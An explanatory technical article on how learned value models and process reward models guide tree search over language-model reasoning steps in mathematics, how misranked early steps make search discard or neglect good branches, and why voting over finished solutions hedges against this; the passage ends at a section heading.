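# Errors of learned value models in guided search over reasoning steps, and voting as a hedge

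## Searching for an answer step by step with a learned scorer

Guided search over reasoning steps is a way to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The language model writes several candidate next steps, a second, learned model scores each partial solution, and a search procedure picks which ones to extend. Researchers have tried it mostly on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The search relies on these scores, so if a poor partial solution scores above a good one, the search extends the poor one, and several common procedures permanently discard the good one. The usual hedge is to take a vote among several finished solutions, so that no single score determines the answer.

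The Game of 24 shows why search can help. A player combines four given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a hundred fairly hard puzzles of this kind. When GPT-4 wrote out its intermediate equations in one pass, it solved 4% of the puzzles, and about 60% of its attempts could no longer reach 24 after the first equation. When it instead proposed several equations at each step, and the search kept the five most promising partial solutions, the success rate rose to 74%. GPT-4 itself scored the partial solutions, using a prompt to rate each one as sure, maybe or impossible. Much of the later work trains a separate model to do the scoring.

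### Prefixes, trees and value

The *policy* is the language model that writes the steps. A *prefix* is a partial solution, made up of the question and the steps written so far. All possible solutions to a question form a tree. The root is the question alone, each node is a prefix, and each branch adds one step, so a finished solution is a path from the root to a leaf. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that moves in this tree are deterministic, because adding a given step to a given prefix always yields the same new prefix. The only randomness is in which step the policy samples.

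The *value* of a prefix s is the probability that the policy, carrying on from there, reaches the correct answer:

V(s) = P(correct answer | prefix s, this policy)

A prefix's value is also the average of the values one step later, each weighted by the probability that the policy writes that step. Suppose a prefix has value 0.5, and the policy has two equally likely next steps, one leading to a value of 0.9 and the other to 0.1. Sampling without a scorer gives a correct answer with probability 0.5. Choosing the step that a scorer ranks higher raises that probability to 0.9 if the ranking is correct and lowers it to 0.1 if the ranking is wrong.

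The value of a prefix depends on both its steps and the policy that completes it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, consider a step that only restates the question. A very capable policy succeeds as often after that step as before it, so the value does not change. Such a policy may also recover from a mistake, so the flawed prefix still has a high value, while a weak policy fails whether the prefix is flawed or sound.

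### How a value model learns

Nobody can compute V(s) exactly, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. A *value model* is a learned model that estimates it. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, showed that final answers are enough to train one. The trainer samples n complete solutions to each training question, checks each final answer, and copies the verdict y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) onto every prefix of that solution. The model f then learns to minimise the squared error (f(s) − y)², averaged over all these prefixes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

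f(s) = (sampled solutions through s that end correctly) ÷ (all sampled solutions through s)

which is an estimate of V(s). If ten sampled solutions share a prefix and seven of them end correctly, the error is smallest at f(s) = 0.7. Cross-entropy, the other common training loss, is −y log f(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − f(s)), and it has its minimum at the same point.

The proof relies on prefixes that recur, but long ones rarely do. A typical training prefix occurs once, with one label, and a good opening is labeled 0 if the policy makes a mistake ten lines later. The network has to average over similar prefixes instead, which is part of why early scores are less reliable than late ones.

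Training the scorer is fairly simple in practice. *LiteSearch* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) sampled eight solutions per training question and fitted Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to output a single number between 0 and 1. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) worked with much longer reasoning traces and used cross-entropy over three outcomes: correct, incorrect and unfinished. It took solutions from models of four sizes, cut them at random points, and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish each one, for a total of 2.5 million labelled traces. The scores therefore estimate the chance that this small model succeeds, but the paper also used them to guide 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies. They are not strictly values for those larger policies, but reusing the scorer saves training and is reasonable as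 long as partial solutions rank in the same order for the larger models.

### Correct steps and promising prefixes

A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores each step and learns from labels on individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), people labelled steps as positive, negative, or neutral, where neutral meant that a step was valid but misleading or a poor idea. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Human labelling on that scale is expensive, but a language model can judge the steps instead, as in one experiment in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025).

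*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without judges. A model completes the solution from a given step several times, eight in the paper's experiments. The step's hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the correct answer, and its soft label is the share of completions that do.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a prefix's value. For a prefix with a true value of 0.5, the soft label has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A prefix with a true value of 0.1 gets a hard label of 1 about 57% of the time. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to treating such counts as exact targets, and train a PRM that outputs an estimate of its own reliability with each score.

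Sampled labels also change what a PRM measures. A human labeller judges whether a step is correct, while sampled continuations test whether the policy is likely to succeed from that point, which is the point's value. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained their PRM on sampled continuations, so in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* they describe its scores as value estimates for the policy that wrote the steps.

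In the Game of 24, a correct step can make the puzzle unsolvable. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 13 − 9 = 4 is correct and leaves 4, 4 and 10, which can make 24 because 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. The step 4 + 9 = 13 is also correct, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so that prefix has a value of zero. A PRM that judged correctness perfectly would give both steps the highest score.

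How much it matters whether a step is helpful as well as correct depends on the task. In 2023, Yu and colleagues experimented with value models and compared two sets of step labels, one for "correct" and one for "correct and helpful towards the answer". The labels agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, but 56.9% of the time on the Game of 24. On GSM8K, a process reward model (PRM) with plain correctness labels guided the search as well as a value model did. With 20 candidates per step, about 66% of the final candidates were correct with either model. On the Game of 24, that PRM failed to guide the search.

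Zhang and colleagues found the same split when they trained PRMs on all three kinds of label and tested them on two tasks. The PRMs trained on human labels were best at finding the first wrong step in a solution, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of catching errors and passing sound solutions) of 56.5, against 46.5 for model-judged labels and 40.1 for sampled ones. The order reversed when the PRMs picked the best of eight finished solutions, with accuracies of 64.9% for human labels, 65.3% for model-judged labels and 65.9% for sampled ones, though gaps that small may be noise.

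Value is the more natural guide for a search, which has to decide where to sample next. Human labels are also risky if they describe another model's solutions. Snell and colleagues found PRM800K largely ineffective for their PaLM 2 policy, and suspected this was because its solutions came from GPT-4.

### The search procedures

In repeated sampling, the policy generates N complete solutions independently, without a scorer to guide it, and any selection happens afterwards. Best-of-N adds a scorer at the end and returns the solution with the highest score. If the scorer is a PRM, its step scores must be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest, and Li and colleagues average them for the standard PRM in their experiments.

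Beam search uses the scorer at every step. The policy generates K candidate prefixes, and the search keeps the b with the highest scores. The policy then generates K/b continuations of each, and the process repeats until the kept candidates are complete. With K = 64 and b = 8, the search permanently discards 56 candidates at every step. Many papers call this breadth-first search. Long reasoning traces have no obvious steps to score, so the value-guided search of Wang and colleagues scores blocks of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead.

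Best-first search keeps every prefix and always extends the one with the highest score. A branch passed over early can be extended later if the scores elsewhere drop below its own. LiteSearch, the method of Wang and colleagues, works this way by default. It stops when a finished solution scores above 0.8, or after 100 rounds.

Depth-first search with a cut-off follows one branch downwards and backs up to the parent when a score falls below a threshold. The version used as a baseline for LiteSearch set the threshold at 0.5 and allowed each prefix at most five children. This method uses little compute, but it abandons a good prefix if the scorer gives it 0.49.

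Monte Carlo tree search records how often it has visited each node and how well those visits turned out. In each round, it walks down the tree, favouring nodes with good average results and giving a bonus to those with few visits. It then adds a new node, evaluates it, and uses the result to update every node on the path. Because of the bonus, the search can return to a branch after one bad score. The method takes many rounds, and Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 as typical for mathematics and logic.

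Search methods can therefore build very different trees with the same budget. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) shows examples from hard competition problems, with a budget of 20,000 tokens per problem. A Monte Carlo variant was still opening branches near the root toward the end of its budget. LiteSearch went deep early, which saves tokens but risks committing to a branch too soon.

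### Settling the answer and measuring the result

A procedure that ends with several finished solutions has to return one answer. It can return the answer from the highest-scoring solution, as best-of-N does, or it can choose an answer by voting. Hard voting counts the solutions that reach each answer, and soft voting adds up their scores.

*Accuracy* is the share of problems for which the returned answer is correct. *Coverage* is the share for which at least one finished solution is correct, so it is the upper limit on accuracy for any top-score rule or vote. With eight samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems, Zhang and colleagues report coverage of 92.0% and an accuracy of 87.1% by hard vote. For the 4.9% of problems that make up the difference, the policy produced at least one correct solution, but the vote returned a wrong answer.

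Papers usually measure computation in *generated tokens*, counting only the policy's output. Wang and colleagues leave the scorer out of the LiteSearch figures because producing one number takes far less computation than generating text. In block-wise search, where the scorer runs only once every few thousand tokens, it accounts for well under 1% of the computation. Its share is larger when it runs after every short step.

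Some comparisons instead match methods by the number of finished solutions. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, count a beam search with b survivors as b solutions. With eight continuations per survivor, the search generates roughly eight times as many tokens as b independent samples. This comparison favors the search, so where the search still loses, it does so despite generating more tokens.

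### The problems and the models

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of problem sets:

| Benchmark | Contents | Usual test set |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take 2 to 8 steps | 1,319 problems |
| TabMWP | Word problems about a table of data | 1,000 sampled problems with free-text answers |
| MATH | High-school competition problems in five levels of difficulty | 500 problems (MATH500) |
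| AIME | American Invitational Mathematics Examination | 30 problems per year |
| HMMT | Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, February, individual part | 30 problems per year |

MATH500 consists of the 500 original test problems that Lightman and colleagues kept for evaluation after adding the other 4,500 to their training data. One problem on AIME or HMMT is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences within one contest mean little.

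The policies are mostly small open models: Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH, Llama3-8B on GSM8K and TabMWP, and reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the contests. The LiteSearch experiments also include Mixtral-8×7B, which is larger in total but uses only part of its weights for each token.

Stronger models have been able to solve many of these problems for some time. In the 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 85.4% of AIME 2024 and 82.3% of AIME 2025 in a single attempt, though it scored lower on HMMT (50.4% for 2024 and 61.1% for 2025). On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had already reached 96.7% by voting over eight answers. Work from 2026 still tests small policies on competition mathematics, because a small model that matches a large one would be cheaper to run. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in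 LLM Serving* (2026), for example, reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PRM-guided search roughly matches the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets.

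## How one misranked step sends the search down the wrong branch

A *misranking* occurs when the scorer places a prefix of lower true value above one of higher true value. Some search procedures then lose the better prefix for good, while others reach it late, perhaps too late. One worked example in the LiteSearch paper includes a score for every step, so we can follow the same numbers through several procedures.

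### Two solutions to one word problem

Wang and colleagues drew the example from questions that LiteSearch failed to solve but that a soft vote over 20 sampled solutions got right. They call it "lemon picked", meaning that they chose it as a bad case. In the question, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases the value of the house by 150%. How much profit does he make? The value model scored two solutions after each step:

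| Step | Correct solution | Score | Failed solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The value rose by 150% of 80,000, which is 120,000 | 0.33 | The total cost was 80,000 + 50,000 = 130,000 | 0.62 |
| 2 | The house is now worth 80,000 + 120,000 = 200,000 | 0.49 | The house is now worth 150% of the cost, which is 195,000 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Josh spent 130,000, so the profit is 70,000 | 0.97 | The profit is 195,000 − 130,000 = 65,000 | 0.35 |

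The value model ranks the finished solutions correctly, scoring the correct one 0.97 and the failed one 0.35. It also halves the failed solution's score as soon as the error appears in step 2. But it misranks the two at step 1, where it scores the correct solution 0.29 lower than the failed one. Below, the *increase prefix* is the question plus the correct solution's first step (0.33), and the *cost prefix* is the question plus the failed solution's first step (0.62).

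### How LiteSearch picks a prefix and sets its budget

LiteSearch repeatedly selects the prefix with the highest v + λp and extends it. Here v is the prefix's score and p is its progress, measured as the number of steps so far divided by the number in the *greedy solution*, which the policy writes by always taking the most probable next token. By default, λ is 0, which makes this plain best-first search.

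The search then writes next steps, or children, for the selected prefix, up to a limit of

b = min(⌈log(1 − e) ÷ (d × log(1 − v))⌉, B)

where d is the depth of the prefix (1 after the first step), e is a target accuracy and B is a cap. The defaults are e = 0.9 and B = 10. Leaving out d, the formula follows from a short argument. If each child leads to the correct answer with probability v, independently of the others, then all b children fail with probability (1 − v)^b. Keeping that probability at or below 1 − e requires at least log(1 − e) ÷ log(1 − v) children. Dividing by d then shrinks the budget as the search goes deeper, which stops the tree from growing out of control.

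For the cost prefix, log 0.1 ÷ log 0.38 is 2.38, which rounds up to 3 children. For the increase prefix, log 0.1 ÷ log 0.67 is 5.75, which rounds up to 6. So a prefix with a low score gets more attempts, but only once the search has selected it.

The search can use this budget in two ways. Batch expansion generates all the children at once. Incremental expansion generates one child and then selects again, and it may return to the same prefix until the budget runs out. With Mixtral-8×7B as the policy, batch expansion solved 82.3% of GSM8K problems using about 550 generated tokens per question. When Wang and colleagues gave every prefix ten children instead, accuracy fell to 80.2% and token use more than tripled, to 1,790 per question.

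In the 2024 preprint, the search returned nothing if no finished solution passed the 0.8 threshold within 100 rounds. In the version that Wang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025, it returns the highest-scoring finished solution instead. A solution scoring 0.35 can therefore still become the answer, but only after the search uses up its rounds.

LiteSearch also has a correction for early scores, because these vary more than late ones. It mixes each score with the greedy solution's score, g:

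v′ = (v + g/d) ÷ (1 + 1/d)

At depth 1 this is the plain average of v and g. The corrected gap between the two prefixes is then

(0.62 + g)/2 − (0.33 + g)/2 = 0.145

whatever the value of g. Because siblings share the same g, the correction halves the gap between them at depth 1 but cannot reverse their order. At depth 2 it shrinks a gap by a third, and at depth 3 by a quarter.

The correction changes the budgets, as Wang and colleagues intended. If the greedy solution scored 0.35, the corrected scores would be 0.485 and 0.34, giving budgets of 4 and 6. If it scored 0.9, the corrected scores would be 0.76 and 0.615, giving budgets of 2 and 3. With batch expansion, removing the correction lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 80.6%, so the correction helps on average, even though it leaves this pair in the wrong order.

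### The same scores in four procedures

Wang and colleagues published the scores of two solutions but no log of the search, so the traces below are only an illustration. In these traces, the policy is assumed to propose both first steps together and, unless stated otherwise, to continue each with the steps in the table.

Greedy search is beam search with a width of 1, so it keeps only the top-scoring candidate at each step. It picks the cost prefix and permanently discards the increase prefix. It then completes the failed solution and returns $65,000. The policy never generates the solution that would have scored 0.97, so that score is never available to reveal the mistake.

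Depth-first search with the 0.5 cut-off abandons the increase prefix, which scores 0.33, and would also have abandoned the correct second step, which scores 0.49. The search cannot recover a solution removed this way, however much budget remains. The cut-off also correctly removes the faulty second step, which scores 0.31. The search then tries other continuations of the cost prefix, up to five in all, and backs up if they all score below the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.32 would have kept the correct solution and still removed the faulty step, but nobody could have picked that number without first seeing the scores.

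With e = 0.9 and uncorrected scores, best-first search also begins with the cost prefix and writes three children for it. One is the faulty step, which scores 0.31. If the other two also score below 0.33, the increase prefix is now the highest-scoring prefix with budget left, and the search returns to it. The correct second step then scores 0.49, and the search selects it next. The third step raises the score to 0.97, which passes the threshold and ends the search. The misranking adds three extra steps to the search.

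That recovery depends on small differences in score. If one of the three children had scored 0.4, the search would have extended that child first, with its own budget of three children. In general, the search has to work through every prefix in the wrong branch that scores above 0.33 before it returns. If it finds a wrong solution that scores above 0.8 before then, it stops with that solution.

A reward for progress can also change which prefix the search extends first. Suppose λ is 0.15 and the greedy solution has three steps. The increase prefix then ranks at 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38, while the faulty second step ranks at 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41, so the search finishes the failed solution first. It still rejects that solution, whose score is 0.35, and can go back. In the experiments, this setting saved nearly 20% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

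In beam search, the outcome depends on the beam width. With a width of 2 and only these two candidates, both prefixes survive the first step. At the second step, the correct solution leads by 0.49 to 0.31, so the early error no longer matters. With 64 candidates and a width of 8, the search drops the increase prefix if at least eight others score above 0.33.

Wang and colleagues ran a beam search that kept five prefixes at each step and gave each one five children. The question has only five children, so all of them survive the first step. The search can drop the correct candidate at the second step, when it keeps only five of 25 and the correct one scores only 0.49.

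Beam search may owe some of its success to tolerating steps that score poorly but lead to higher scores later, as the first two steps of the correct solution do here. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) gives this explanation for why a form of beam search had the highest mean accuracy of the tree searches, although its lead over the next few methods was not statistically significant. None of the tree searches beat best-of-N.

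The LiteSearch experiments allow a rough comparison of the procedures on GSM8K, all with the same value model and Mixtral as the policy. Depth-first search with the cut-off solved 72.2% of the problems at 220 tokens per question. Beam search solved 80.1% at 2,220 tokens, and LiteSearch with batch expansion solved 82.3% at 550. Depth-first search used far fewer tokens than the other two, so deleting good prefixes does not fully explain its lower accuracy. Beam search used four times as many tokens as LiteSearch and still solved slightly fewer problems, so the amount of computation does not fully explain the differences either.

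### A true first step in a failed solution

The failed solution correctly begins by finding that Josh spent $130,000, a sum the correct solution computes in its third step. Step 2 wrongly treats a rise *of* 150% as a rise *to* 150% and applies it to the total cost instead of the purchase price. After step 1, the policy could still write that the value rose by $120,000 to $200,000 and reach the right answer. A greedy search that sampled several second steps would avoid this error if a correct one scored highest.

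Wang and colleagues describe the increase prefix as "actually of higher quality". This is plausible, because the hard part of the question, what the 150% applies to, is already settled in the increase prefix but still open in the cost prefix. But a single completion of each prefix cannot prove it. If both scores were exactly right, the policy would succeed 62% of the time from the cost prefix and 33% of the time from the increase prefix. One attempt from each would still fail from the cost prefix and succeed from the increase prefix with probability 0.38 × 0.33, or about one time in eight. The example also comes from a set of known failures, where such patterns are more common.

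Confirming a misranking requires sampling many continuations from each prefix, using the same policy that the search uses. If the true values were 0.62 and 0.33, eight continuations from each prefix would estimate the difference with a standard error of about 0.24, almost as large as the difference. A hundred from each would reduce the standard error to about 0.07.

### When the search deletes a good branch

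Greedy search, beam search and depth-first search with a cut-off can *delete* a good branch, meaning that they discard its prefix and cannot return to it. Best-first search can *starve* the branch instead, keeping the prefix available but extending other prefixes until it reaches its compute limit.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, attribute the harm to two scoring errors. A score that is too low can permanently remove a promising branch, and a score that is too high can waste budget on a bad one. Because the search ranks branches against each other, either error can have both effects. For example, the increase prefix loses its place to the cost prefix if its own score is too low or if the cost prefix's score is too high.

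A prefix is *viable* if some continuation of it still reaches the correct answer. When the candidates include both viable and non-viable prefixes, greedy search loses the answer exactly when a non-viable prefix outscores every viable one. Beam search of width w loses it only when at least w non-viable prefixes do. Yu and colleagues, in their 2025 work on scaling flaws, call this a *selection failure*, meaning that the candidates included valid paths but the scorer ranked them all too low for the search to continue any.

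By this definition, a selection failure occurs if the search keeps only the faulty 195,000 step and discards a sound alternative. Choosing the cost prefix one step earlier is not a selection failure, because that prefix is still viable. Misranking two viable prefixes lowers the chance of success, but success remains possible.

The risk also grows with the length of the solution, because a search that deletes prefixes must avoid losing the last viable one at every step. If the chance of losing it is 5% at each step, a viable prefix survives ten steps only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Joo and Klabjan prove a general bound of this form for greedy search and extend the argument to beams.

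Generating more candidates may not help. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies beam search that prunes prefixes by their probability under the policy. It describes a case in which the policy favours worse prefixes and the search fails with a constant probability at every sample size. A learned scorer with a consistent bias poses a similar danger, because extra samples do not remove the bias. Best-of-N and majority voting may do better in such cases because they wait until the solutions are complete before choosing. In the house-flipping example, that would mean comparing 0.97 with 0.35.

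Some scorers provide the right information one step too late. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a simple case in which the policy writes a string of 0s and 1s and earns more reward for each 1. The scorer returns the exact value of the string as it stood before the latest digit. Its score is the same whichever digit comes next, so a procedure that uses it only to choose the next digit does no better than the policy alone. The score does reveal whether the previous digit was a good choice, but a search can use this information only if it can still go back to the alternative.

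Search can discard a good branch even when the scores are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which beam search rejects every path with the good first step unless the beam is exponentially wide. In tasks with graded rewards, a prefix with one excellent continuation and many poor ones can have a low value, because value is an average.

### When the search runs out of budget

Starvation long predates language models. Harvey and Ginsberg (1995), in *Limited Discrepancy Search*, analysed depth-first search that tries the preferred option first and backs up from dead ends, without a score cut-off. This search never permanently discards an option. But if an early choice leads into a large region with no solutions, the search may spend all its time there, because it revisits its latest decisions first and the early choice last.

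They calculated the effect for a tree 30 decisions deep, with two options at each decision. When one option was a dead end, the heuristic preferred the other option seven times out of eight. The first path succeeded with probability 0.21, and continuing the search for the time needed to follow 30 paths barely raised that figure. Their alternative, which departs from the heuristic at one decision at a time, reached a success probability of 0.8 after 11 paths.

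Best-first search can return directly to an early branch, but noisy scores can still make it use up its budget on positions that only look better. Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021), in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, tested the search on an artificial grid with six dimensions and ten positions along each. Each position's score was its negative distance to the goal plus random noise, and every expansion included at least one move toward the goal. With a budget of 500 positions, the search succeeded 99.9% of the time when the noise had a standard deviation of 3, 14.2% when it was 10, and 0.6% when it was 20.

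The noise in that test was independent across positions, which is unlikely for a learned model. But Czechowski and colleagues also measured a trained value model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Among nearby positions equally far from the solution, the model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.43, while moving one step closer to the solution raised the score by only 1.34 on average. In 64% of cases, at least one of these equally distant positions outscored the best next move.

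Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, found a similar problem when language models solve mathematics questions. They scored ten correct solutions to each GSM8K question and found that the scores varied widely, especially on hard questions. They describe two ways this takes search effort away from good branches. The search may stay in one branch that looks best locally, or switch between branches so often that it leaves many unfinished.

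In experiments by Wang and colleagues, best-first search solved 82.4% of GSM8K at 2,470 tokens per question. Best-of-10 with the same value model solved 81.9% at 830 tokens, about a third as many. Some of the search's extra tokens went to duplicate steps, such as 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7, which it extended separately. When they left the duplicates in place and only made the scores steadier, by changing the training targets and averaging two value models, accuracy rose to 84.7% and token use fell to 2,250. Some of that gain in accuracy may come from better scoring of finished solutions.

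## Why scores for early steps are the least reliable

In the house-flipping example, the value model ranked the two finished solutions correctly but misranked their first steps. Larger measurements also show that learned scores match the final outcome less closely near the start of a solution than near the end. There are three possible causes. After an early step, most of the solution is still unwritten, so even a perfect scorer could not reliably predict how it will end. Training labels are noisier for early prefixes. Competing first steps often have almost the same true value, so a small scoring error can reverse their order.

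Better training can reduce the errors in the scores, but it cannot remove uncertainty about steps that the policy has not generated yet.

### How scores change along a solution

Wang and colleagues evaluated the LiteSearch value model with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). Lower is better, and a model that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. The Brier score fell from 0.21 at the first steps to 0.14 at the last. They considered this a small change and took it as a sign that even early scores were good enough to guide a search.

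They also examined the questions where the search failed but a soft vote over 20 solutions succeeded, including the house-flipping example. For each question, they ranked the 20 solutions by score and recorded the rank of the highest-scoring correct one. This rank averaged 3.0 with the scores after the first step and 1.4 with the final scores. So after one step, two wrong solutions on average outscored every correct one.

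The choice of questions exaggerates this contrast. Questions on which the search failed are more likely to have low scores on good first steps. Questions on which the soft vote succeeded are more likely to have accurate final scores, because the vote uses those scores as weights. If k of the 20 solutions were correct and the ranking were random, the best correct one would have an average rank of 21 ÷ (k + 1), or 3.0 for six correct solutions and 1.9 for ten. Compared with this baseline, the first-step scores may have been no better than chance on these questions.

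*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* reports a similar decline for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, tested with a Qwen policy of the same size on 23 problem sets. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 25% of the variation in correctness near the end and about 14% ten steps earlier.

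The paper measures distance from the *end* of the solution, so its result agrees with LiteSearch that earlier steps have less reliable scores, although the abstract's phrase "degrades with reasoning depth" could suggest the opposite. Some of the decline may come from a change in the mix of problems. The average solution had fewer than ten steps, so only long solutions have a step that far from the end, and these may belong to harder problems.

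The same paper compared search methods, with these average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy | Runs that reached a final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Beam search, best version | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 52.7% |

The paper attributes the tree searches' weak results to their use of unreliable scores for unfinished solutions. Beam search's gap to best-of-8 is not statistically significant, so it needs little explanation. Best-first search did much worse, partly because it reached a final answer only about half the time. It also generated eight times as many tokens as best-of-8. Poor scores may have kept it from finishing, but its 46.0% result does not measure how often it chose the wrong branch.

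In these experiments, best-of-8 did no better when it averaged the scores of all the steps (72.1%) than when it used only the last one (72.7%), so the earlier scores added nothing useful to the choice between finished solutions. Among the tree searches, a Monte Carlo tree search that used the PRM only on finished solutions had the best average rank across the problem sets.

### What a perfect scorer would achieve

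A falling Brier score seems to show that the scorer makes its largest errors early. To check this, let Y be the outcome, V the true value of a prefix and f its score, and write E[·] for the average over all prefixes at a given step. Then

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − V)²] + E[V(1 − V)]

The first term on the right is the *model error*, the squared distance between the score and the true value. The second is the *outcome uncertainty*, which remains even if every score is right, so a perfect value model has a Brier score of E[V(1 − V)]. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that perfect calibration does not usually reduce the Brier score to zero.

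Outcome uncertainty cannot rise as the policy adds steps, because a prefix's value is the average of the values one step later. Each step lowers the uncertainty by the average squared change in value, which is never negative.

Suppose a question has value 0.6. The policy has two equally likely first steps, one leading to a value of 0.9 and the other to 0.3, and the second step completes the solution. A perfect scorer would then get these results:

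| Point in the solution | True values | Brier score | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | none |
| After step 1 | 0.9 or 0.3 | (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 2 = 0.15 | 0.61 |
| After step 2 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.15 to 0, even though the scorer never makes an error. The correlation rises for the same reason. So the LiteSearch and PRM results do not by themselves show that model error is concentrated in the early steps.

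The LiteSearch figures are even compatible with a smaller model error at the first step than at the last. A finished solution has a value of 1 or 0, with no outcome uncertainty left, so a Brier score of 0.14 at that point is all model error. At the first step, the model error is the Brier score of 0.21 minus the outcome uncertainty, so it is below 0.14 if that uncertainty is above 0.07. An uncertainty of 0.07 is fairly low. It is the average if a third of the prefixes have a value of 0.3 or 0.7 and the policy is certain to succeed or fail from the rest.

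The ranks have the same weakness. A solution can begin with an excellent step and go wrong later, and a high rank for that first step is still correct.

Misrankings come only from model error, not from uncertainty about the outcome. If the scores equalled the true values, the search would always rank the more promising prefix first, even though some of its choices would still fail.

### Noisier labels for early steps

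However, outcome uncertainty can cause model error through the training labels. A label copied from a single final answer has variance V(1 − V) around the prefix's true value. This is the same quantity as before, so early labels are noisier on average. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for LiteSearch, saying that value models learn inefficiently when the reward comes late and only once.

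Sampling n continuations from each prefix divides this variance by n, but early labels are still noisier than late ones on average. Early prefixes recur more often, so the model can average several noisy labels for the same early prefix, while a late prefix may have only one, less noisy label. Whether this averaging outweighs the extra noise depends on the training data.

Labels from sampled continuations can also mislead a PRM that should judge whether a step is correct, because they depend on what the policy does later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two such errors. A wrong step gets a high label if the policy later corrects itself, and a correct step gets a low label if the policy later fails. More steps follow an early step, so there are more chances for either error. A prefix's value includes the chance of later recovery or failure,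 so these labels are not errors for a value model.

Judging whether a step is correct does not require predicting how the solution will turn out, so the step's position should matter less. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning about text and images, supports this. Models judged individual steps about equally well wherever the error was, and sometimes better at later steps, perhaps because they had more context. When the task was to find the right path through a solution, they generally did worse the later the error came.

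### Rival steps with similar values

How much can one step change the value of a prefix? Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, derive an exact answer from Bayes' rule. They apply it to single tokens, but it works for whole steps too. If the odds of success are V ÷ (1 − V), then

odds after the step = odds before × P(step | correct ending) ÷ P(step | incorrect ending)

A step therefore raises the value only if the policy writes it more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. Suppose a question has value 0.6, which gives odds of 1.5. A first step that appears in 30% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones raises the odds to 2.25 and the value to 0.69. A first step that is equally common in both leaves the value at 0.6. Many first steps probably leave the value unchanged in this way, such as restating the question or working out a sum that every approach needs.

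*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured these changes on a sample of MATH problems by continuing solutions from each step. Most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. In one example, the model always reached the correct answer after a single decisive step. A prefix's value is the average over its possible next steps, so where most of those steps leave the value unchanged, they must have similar values. The measurement pools steps from all positions, so it describes typical steps, not early ones in particular.

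Small differences make misrankings common even if the scorer is equally accurate at every depth. Suppose the scores of two rival steps have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.15:

| True difference in value | Chance of the wrong order | Average loss in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41% | 0.020 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.035 |
| 0.60 | 0.2% | 0.001 |

The last column multiplies the first two. When the difference is very small, the scorer is often wrong but the search loses little, and when the difference is very large, the scorer is almost never wrong. The search loses the most on average in between, where the choice matters and the scorer still often gets it wrong. A high rate of misranking at the first step is therefore not enough to show that errors there do the most damage.

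How much rival first steps differ in value also depends on the task. In the Game of 24, they can differ greatly, because the first equation often makes 24 impossible to reach.

### Comparing scores with success rates

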